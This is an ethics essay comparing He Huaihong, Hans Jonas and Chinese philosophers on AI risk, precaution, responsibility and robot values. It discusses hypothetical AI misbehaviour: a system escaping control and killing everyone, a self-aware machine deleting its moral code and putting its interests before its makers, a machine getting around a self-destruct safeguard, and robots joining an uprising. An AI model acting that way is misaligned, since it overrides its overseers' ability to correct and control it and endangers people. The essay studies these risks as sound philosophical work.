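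Jonas argued that earlier ethics dealt with acts whose effects were near in time and place. Modern technology can change the climate or the human genome, and its effects spread, accumulate and sometimes cannot be undone. People's power to produce these effects also exceeds their ability to predict them. Zhang and Li add that Jonas thought the line between pure and applied science was disappearing, since researchers could already create irreversible biological material in the laboratory. An AI experiment could raise the same problem if the system could act outside the laboratory while its makers were still studying it.

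He therefore proposed a new imperative, that people should act so that the effects of what they do are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". The word "genuine" excludes a future in which humans survive only as the well-fed pets of machines. Jonas thought Kant's test could not establish this duty, because a generation can will without contradiction that it should live splendidly and be the last. Zhang and Li describe the new imperative as an extension of Kant's into the future. It also applies more to collective action, especially politics, than to individual conduct, and its test is an action's consequences rather than, as in Kant, the will behind it.

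The duty runs in one direction. Jonas's model is the parent of a newborn, who must care for the child because it is helpless. Zhang and Li contrast this with the custom of raising children as support for one's old age, in which the parent expects something back. Future people are like the newborn, since the living can harm them and they can do nothing in return. He Huaihong's guide for treating things is one-sided in the same way.

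Jonas gives a reason not to see the machine as the helpless child and its maker as the parent. Jonas held that a living thing has a stake in its own existence because it must keep working to stay alive. In a 1950s essay on cybernetics, he argued that a torpedo that steers itself towards a ship serves a purpose but has none of its own. By that standard, the maker owes responsibility to the people and other living beings the machine could harm. This agrees with He Huaihong's emphasis on life, and both positions are weak if something can suffer without being alive.

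Jonas and He Huaihong disagree more about the place of humans. Jonas criticised all traditional ethics as human-centred and thought that nature had a worth of its own. In practice their views are closer, since Jonas wanted to raise the standing of animals and plants without lowering that of people, and he still held that humans are responsible first to other humans. He also recommended reviving the old virtues of temperance and moderation, which are close to the self-restraint and the middle way that He Huaihong finds in ritual and wisdom.

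### A wager with everything at stake

Jonas's imperative forbids people to endanger humanity, and he offers the heuristics of fear for cases where they are unsure whether they are doing so. He argues that people should deliberately imagine the worst a technology could do, partly because they often discover what they value only when they see it threatened. When forecasts conflict and the stakes are ultimate, they should give the forecast of disaster more weight than the forecast of benefit. By fear he meant a reasoned fear on behalf of others, rather than panic or everyday timidity, and he thought people have to cultivate it because the victims are distant. TheCollector's *Hans Jonas on Responsibility in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* applies this approach to chatbots such as ChatGPT, recommending that people consider the harms before they welcome the technology.

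The obvious alternative is to maximise expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A similar approach, which maximises the fulfilment of preferences, is influential in AI ethics. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, attributes this influence to an "optimizing mindset" common among computer scientists and economists.

Suppose a government can let a very capable AI system run medical research without supervision. There is a 90 per cent chance that the system's discoveries will save ten million lives, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that it will escape control and kill all eight billion people alive. Otherwise nothing much happens. The expected benefit is 0.9 × 10 million, or nine million lives. The expected loss is 0.001 × 8 billion, or eight million lives. Going ahead therefore has a net expected benefit of one million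 lives.

The answer changes if the government also counts future people. If there will be 100 billion of them, a low figure if humanity lasts for many thousands of years, the expected loss rises to 108 million lives, and by this calculation the government should reject the project. If engineers then reduce the chance of disaster to one in a million, the expected loss falls to 108,000 lives, and the government can approve it. The result depends on the probability of escape and the number of future people, and nobody knows either well.

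Jonas's rule forbids every version of the project if the danger is real, because he held that no one may make the existence of humanity as a whole "a stake in the hazards of action". A person may bet their own savings, and perhaps part of what others own, but the people who would lose everything here never agreed to the risk. Jonas also pointed out that large technological projects take big steps and allow few mistakes, unlike evolution, which proceeds by small steps and can tolerate many. The rule does not need a precise probability, which is an advantage when the estimates are guesses. Its disadvantage is that making a project a thousand times safer does not change the verdict.

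### Does the rule forbid too much?

A person with enough imagination can connect almost any technology to the end of the world. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong precautionary principles are paralysing, because precautions carry risks too. A government that rejects medical AI, for example, might lack a treatment in a terrible pandemic. If both choices could lead to extinction, a rule against risking extinction forbids both. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an article on Chinese AI law in the Hong Kong journal *二十一世紀*, similarly warns that "risk anxiety" can take over regulation when people lump different dangers together and treat AI as a single thing, regardless of its stage of development, abilities and uses.

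Jonas had part of an answer. He allowed a statesman to gamble everything to avert a supreme evil, but never to gain a supreme good, because people can live without the supreme good but not with the supreme evil. If a pandemic were about to end humanity and only a dangerous AI could stop it, his rule would permit the risk. The exception does not apply to the example above, because the project offers a large improvement to a world that would survive without it. Real cases are often harder to judge, since supporters of almost any project can describe it as a rescue.

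The rule also needs a threshold for which fears count. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner narrowed the precautionary principle by borrowing conditions from Rawls. In his version, people should guard against the worst outcome when they have no reliable probabilities, when they care little about gains beyond what they can already secure, and when the alternatives include outcomes they could hardly accept. Gardiner added that these outcomes must be realistic. That requirement excludes the fantasies, but the second condition weakens the case for refusing the medical project, because people care a great deal about saving ten million lives.

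Limits on means offer a better way out of the dilemma than a ban. The government could let the system propose drugs but deny it control of laboratories and the ability to copy itself. If this version had a 90 per cent chance of saving six million lives, its expected benefit would be 5.4 million. The restriction would reduce the expected number of lives saved by 3.6 million. That is a large loss, but the restriction would keep most of the benefit if it also removed any realistic route to extinction. In *从科学文化看人工智能发展的“可能”与“应当”*, an article on what is possible and what ought to be done with AI, Wang Qian and Zhang Wei (王前 and 张卫) recommend assessing decisions in advance and then reviewing them in stages. Such reviews would let people loosen limits that prove unnecessary, but they would have to come before any irreversible step.

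### When the duties conflict

The patients who would have lived if the government had accepted the full system are existing people, while most of the people the limits protect do not exist yet. Under Kant's ethics, the government should help the patients but has some latitude in how, and refusing to run a dangerous machine for them does not use them merely as means. Rawls would have each generation save enough for the next to maintain just institutions, because people behind the veil of ignorance do not know which generation they belong to, but he did not require unlimited sacrifices from the living. Jonas puts humanity's continued existence before any improvement in present lives, so he would accept the largest losses among the patients.

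The conflict is sharper over how to enforce the limits. Suppose a government could stop a fatal project only by secretly watching every AI researcher and lying to the public about it. Kant condemned lying even for good ends. Rawls wanted public power to rest on principles that citizens could know and accept, and he gave their basic liberties priority over other social benefits. Jonas, however, suggested in *The Imperative of Responsibility* that a well-informed tyranny might impose necessary sacrifices more easily than a democracy, and that a useful falsehood might be necessary if people could not bear the truth.

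He Huaihong cannot easily follow Jonas here, since he forbids lying and requires officials to answer to citizens. But he also calls the preservation of the species a natural principle, and he does not say in *New Principles* which principle should take priority if only a lie would save the species. He accepts such gaps because he thinks any set of moral principles can only be a framework and must leave room for judgement.

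## How his position compares with other Chinese approaches

Chinese philosophers disagree about what makes an intelligent machine dangerous, whether people should shape its values or restrict its powers, and what moral standing it could have. He Huaihong's principles suggest that a machine becomes dangerous when its power exceeds people's control over it, and that people should restrict that power first. The principles give the machine no moral claims of its own.

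In *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, Di Toro (2026) describes a Chinese debate whose emphasis differs from He Huaihong's. The Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist ideas she introduces favour harmony between humans and machines and do not place humans at the top of the universe. She finds the same theme in a Chinese government committee's 2021 norms, which call for "human–computer harmony and friendliness". But the norms also hold humans ultimately responsible, and in a 2022 paper the foreign ministry tells governments to consider worst cases, so official policy is also compatible with He Huaihong's concerns. Neither Di Toro nor Hou discusses him, so a comparison has to start from his principles rather than from a direct debate.

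### Confucian rules for robots

JeeLoo Liu, a philosopher at California State University, Fullerton, wants engineers to build Confucian virtues into robots. In 2017 she derived three rules from the *Analects*:

1. Loyalty (*zhong*): a robot must above all fulfil its assigned role.
2. Reciprocity (*shu*): a robot must not do to people what they would most dislike if it has another option.
3. Humaneness (*ren*): a robot must help people who are trying to become morally better, unless this breaks the first two rules, and must refuse to help with evil projects.

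In *Confucian Robotic Ethics*, Liu (2023) expands the list to seven by adding trustworthiness, flexible judgement, humility and respect. She leaves out filial piety because a robot devoted to its designer as a child is to a parent could endanger everyone else. A robot has no dislikes of its own to use in applying the rule of reciprocity, so she proposes programming a scale of human preferences into it.

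Liu tests the rules on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Most people would pull the lever but not push the man. Liu's robot would never push him. It would pull the lever if it were the trolley's driver or a railway worker, because preventing the accident would be part of its job, but not if it were a passer-by.

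She argues that the alternatives do worse. A robot that maximised benefits could sacrifice people without the inhibitions that restrain humans. Isaac Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction, so it rules out every option in both trolley cases. Alan Winfield and colleagues built a robot with a similar rule to save other robots, which stood in for humans, from falling into a hole. It succeeded when one was in danger, but when two were, it dithered in almost half of the trials and lost both.

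Liu's reason for putting loyalty first is close to He Huaihong's concern about power. She thinks AI could become so powerful that people should design it for specific roles, and that a "universal robot" would be a mistake. But her rule mainly governs what a robot should do, whereas a limit on means would restrict what it can do. Liu allows that her preference scale might rank radical injustice as worse than physical harm, and accepts that robots with a suitable role and ranking could join an uprising against such injustice. Whoever wrote the ranking would then have great influence over when robots use force, though a robot without access to weapons would be safer under any ranking.

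Hou summarises two Chinese criticisms of Liu's original rules, both from 2020. Wu Tongli accuses Liu of assuming that a complete set of rules, strictly followed, will keep a robot out of moral danger. In her example of a driverless car that always protects its passengers, for instance, Liu ignores the possibility that the pedestrian is a child or a pregnant woman. Wu adds that the Confucian virtues are ways of responding to particular people in a community, and lose most of their meaning when they become a list of instructions. Liu's later rule about flexible judgement partly meets this objection, but it means people can no longer predict the robot's behaviour from the rules, which was one of the attractions of having them.

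Fang Xudong, who also thought Liu's restrictions would leave AI a mere machine, objects that putting loyalty first leads to moral indifference. A robot gardener that followed Liu's rules would have no duty to save Mencius's child at the well, because rescuing children is not a gardener's job. This is a serious problem for a theory that claims to be Confucian, but less serious for someone who wants robots to stay within their roles for safety, who can admit that the gardener lacks *ren* and rely on humans to protect the child.

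Other philosophers are also confident about building values into machines. Sui and Sunday Grève, who work at Peking University, argue that a Confucian algorithm gives the best solution to one variety of trolley problem for driverless cars. Yang Qingfeng told Xinmin Weekly (2025) that engineers should rigidly fix some of a humanoid robot's basic values without limiting its capacity to evolve, and should leave some room for unsupervised learning. He wants people to regard such robots as "potential others" rather than mere tools. Yang's position nearly reverses He Huaihong's priorities. His proposal also depends on the fixed values surviving while the rest of the robot changes, which is hard to guarantee in a machine that keeps learning after its makers have tested it.

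### One body with all things

The idea that humans and all other beings form one body (*wanwu yiti*, 万物一体) is more favorable to machines. Hou traces it to the *Zhuangzi* and to the Confucian classic *Zhongyong*. The eleventh-century Confucian Zhang Zai, whom Di Toro quotes, called all people his brothers and sisters and all things his companions. Wang Yangming (1472–1529) extended the compassion that people feel for their relatives to animals, plants and even stones.

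Zhu Cheng applied this idea to AI in 2020. According to Hou, Zhu regards AI as an extension of the human will, because people made it by imitating themselves, and as a place where humans and the world of objects merge. On this view, people should stress what unites them with AI. Peng Guoxiang argued in the same year that people see conscious AI as a threat because they assume it should be a tool under their control. If they instead treated an AI with consciousness and feelings as a human-like creature, it might become a friend.

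Peng is right that someone who starts out hostile may never discover whether friendship is possible. But people can fear a powerful machine without believing in human supremacy. A villager can fear a flood without thinking that people rank above rivers, and a machine that used up the world's fresh water would harm animals and plants as well as humans. Zhu's description of AI as an extension of the human will fits today's AI better than Peng's because it does not depend on consciousness, but such an extension can be as dangerous as the will itself.

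The idea of one body also allows some parts to take priority over others. Wang Yangming observed that people use their hands and feet to protect their heads, though all belong to the same body, and that they feed plants to animals and kill animals to feed their parents. Someone who accepts the doctrine can therefore still restrict machines to protect people. He Huaihong could agree with much of the doctrine, since he also thinks humanity depends on the rest of nature, but he would need a further reason to call a machine a companion.

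Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who builds brain-inspired AI, supports coexistence with AI but urges strong caution. In his slides *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, he writes that AI may become a tool, a partner or an enemy, and sets the goal of a "symbiotic society" of humans and living AI. He thinks aligning AI with human values will not be enough, because human values must also adapt, and people change more slowly than machines. He still insists that people must keep meaningful control.

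By February 2026, Zeng was arguing in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* that safety must come first and that developers should not lower safeguards to preserve a model's capabilities. Zeng would rather slow down than risk an irreversible disaster, a position close to He Huaihong's. As a long-term solution, however, he hopes that superintelligence will develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself. He uses the term for AI that surpasses humans in every respect and probably has a consciousness of its own. Developers now train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and he expects this method to fail with superintelligence.

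Zeng's laboratory is trying to build the beginnings of this morality. He describes a sequence in which a machine first perceives itself, then distinguishes itself from others, then understands and shares their feelings, and finally acts for their benefit. His group has worked on robots that recognise themselves in a mirror and on a model of robot pain. These are early steps, and a robot that passes a mirror test may still not care about anyone. The plan also has a dangerous middle stage, because a machine that understands human feelings without sharing them is well equipped to manipulate people.

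Di Toro doubts that engineers can separate empathy from a body. The Chinese word *xin* (心), "heart-mind", covers thought, emotion and desire together, and she asks whether a being that feels nothing can have empathy. Fu Changzhen (付长珍, 2026) is more hopeful. In *见与未见*, an article on seeing and moral feeling in Confucian ethics, Fu argues that Confucian empathy, which begins when one person sees another, could help provide a philosophical basis for AI with a body. Cameras and arms may be necessary for such empathy, but they do not supply the feeling it requires.

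Another problem with asking people to adapt their values is that they could end up adapting to whatever goals the machines turn out to have. *人工智能价值对齐中的元价值规范探析* (2026), a paper on the norms behind value alignment, accepts that any particular value may need revision. As a safeguard, it requires the fullest possible reasons for the revision and a test of whether everyone could adopt the resulting way of living with machines. He Huaihong's minimum duties would set a firmer boundary, since he would not allow any revision of the rule against killing innocents.

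### Self-awareness as the danger

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who also contributed to the volume Bing Song edited, rejects the kind of machine Zeng hopes for. He argues that machines are meant to surpass human ability and that this is no cause for alarm, even when a program beats everyone at Go. In his view, a machine becomes dangerous when it is aware of itself and can reflect on its own rules, because it may then put its interests before those of its makers.

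For this reason Zhao opposes giving AI human emotions and values. People hold conflicting values, so a machine that adopted one group's values might come to despise everyone else. Desire and emotion also make cruelty possible. And a self-aware machine would have little reason to keep a moral code that served humans at its own expense, so it would probably delete the code as it would a virus. Of these arguments, the last is the most damaging to Liu's approach if engineers apply that approach to superintelligence. It is weaker against Zeng, who wants the machine to develop a morality it would regard as its own.

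Ding's *The Bostrom of China?* summarises the safety conditions Zhao set out in an earlier essay. Humans and superintelligence would need practically unlimited energy, so that they did not compete for it, and engineers would design the machine to destroy itself if it tried to modify its programming. Zhao has since acknowledged that a sufficiently clever machine might get around this safeguard, or might trigger it after people had come to depend on the machine for survival. He concludes that the only sure protection is to prohibit all-powerful AI that can reflect on itself. He thinks this would require a new world political order, which he calls *tianxia* ("all under heaven"), because competing states and companies cannot be trusted to refrain from building such AI.

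Zhao and He Huaihong both want to limit what machines can do, and both appeal to the continuation of life (*sheng*) as the standard. They disagree about which ability to limit. Zhao believes that people can control any machine without self-awareness, however powerful. This is probably his weakest claim. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a short program that had no awareness of anything, yet it copied itself between computers much faster than he had intended and disabled thousands of them.

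Self-awareness is also difficult to prohibit, since there is no agreed test for it. Zhao's self-destruct device would respond to a program's attempt to change itself, which is easier to detect, but ordinary software has been able to change itself for decades. He Huaihong avoids the problem by restricting powers that inspectors can check, such as control of weapons. But as Zhao points out, a machine that starts choosing its own goals may find uses for abilities that everyone had considered harmless, and a list of restricted powers could miss this risk.

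### Who bears responsibility

Li Jianhua regards ethical relations as exclusively human and holds that people bear full responsibility for AI. Li argues that a robot cannot be responsible because it is not aware of itself and cannot explain its actions. For Li, the "ethics of robots" therefore means the ethics of the people who design, develop, apply and operate them.

This is close to He Huaihong's view that only humans are moral agents. It stops a company from blaming its product, but it does not help the company decide whether to give the product safer values or fewer powers. Full responsibility also works best when someone can be punished or pay compensation afterwards, so it gives little protection against a disaster that leaves nobody to punish or to pay compensation. Jonas's forward-looking responsibility fills part of this gap. Li's argument about explanation may also need revision,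 since chatbots can now produce explanations of what they did, though these may not be accurate.

Luo Ao and Li Tao (罗傲 and 李韬, 2026) argue in *基于道德调节机制的人工智能责任伦理何以可能* for a responsibility ethics that goes beyond human-centredness. They build on the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, who studies how technologies mediate between people and the world. A technology amplifies some perceptions and reduces others, and invites some actions and inhibits others. A driver-assistance system, for example, may encourage safer driving but also make the driver less alert.

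Luo and Li Tao describe three stages in AI's moral role. It starts as a tool that carries its designers' rules, becomes a partner in moral decisions, and may eventually act almost as a subject. Their example of an early third stage is a Hangzhou traffic system that adjusts signals in response to live data. The example is unconvincing because adapting to traffic requires no moral judgement, and they concede that such systems are far from being real moral subjects. Their main argument does not need the third stage, because it bases AI's moral importance on its influence over people. They spread responsibility across designers, users, the technology and the society around it.

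Luo and Li Tao argue that the name of Tesla's Autopilot encourages drivers to trust the system too much, while the company points out that drivers must supervise it. This leaves a gap in responsibility between the company and the driver. Extending responsibility to the car could widen the gap, because a car cannot apologise or pay damages. Li Jianhua could use the same case to argue that the company and the driver should each answer for more. Duan Weiwen offers a practical way to divide responsibility between those who design a system and those who control it.

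The disagreement is smaller in practice, since He Huaihong and Li Jianhua could both support Luo and Li Tao's call for AI systems that people can understand, interrupt and correct. Luo and Li Tao also warn that a system that can only give advice may still change what people notice and how carefully they think, a danger that a list of the machine's powers would not show.

### A care robot at the roadside

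In an invented case, a robot is walking with a woman who has dementia. She becomes confused and turns towards a busy road, and no human is close enough to reach her. The robot could hold her back with its arms.

For He Huaihong, the main decision comes earlier, when people choose whether to give the robot the power to restrain people. A complete ban could let the woman die, which would defeat the purpose of a principle meant to protect life. But restraint is a form of coercion, and a faulty software update could make thousands of robots hold their patients at once. His principles would favour a narrow power, with motors too weak to injure her even if the software failed and an alarm that calls a nurse as soon as the robot takes hold.

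Liu's robot would hold the woman because keeping her safe is part of its role, and she would presumably prefer a few seconds of restraint to death. A delivery robot passing by would have no such duty. Liu's rules would permit it to help, since holding an arm is not like pushing a man off a bridge, but Fang could fairly object that the robot should be required to help.

Peng and Zhu would want the robot to act as a good companion. Zeng would hope it acted from something like compassion, while a nurse could still overrule it. If the robot really had feelings, people would also have to ask what they could demand of it, because ordering it to step in front of a car would no longer be like damaging a wheelchair.

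Zhao would not object to a strong robot as long as it lacked self-awareness, and he would see no need for it to have compassion. But his self-destruct device could cause trouble here. If the robot tried to alter its program while holding the woman and the device shut it down, it might release her into the traffic. Zhao himself has the same worry on a larger scale, about depending on a machine that destroys itself.

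Li Jianhua would hold the people who built and operated the robot responsible for a bruise or a death. Luo and Li Tao would also ask whether nurses had become less watchful since the robot arrived. In *机器人养老是解决老龄化问题的出路吗？*, an article on robots in elderly care, Wang Jue (王珏, 2024) uses Confucian role ethics to ask whether robots should take over human roles or only assist people in them. If no nurse is nearby because of the robot, staffing is part of the cause.

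So all of them could accept that the robot should hold the woman. They would differ more if the robot had misjudged her, and she was thinking clearly and only wanted to cross the road to see her sister. A loyal or compassionate robot would still stop her, and one with no self-awareness could hold her just as long. Human control would help if a nurse answered the alarm in time. If nobody answered, the weak motors would let her pull free, but they would also let her do so when she was confused and a car was coming.
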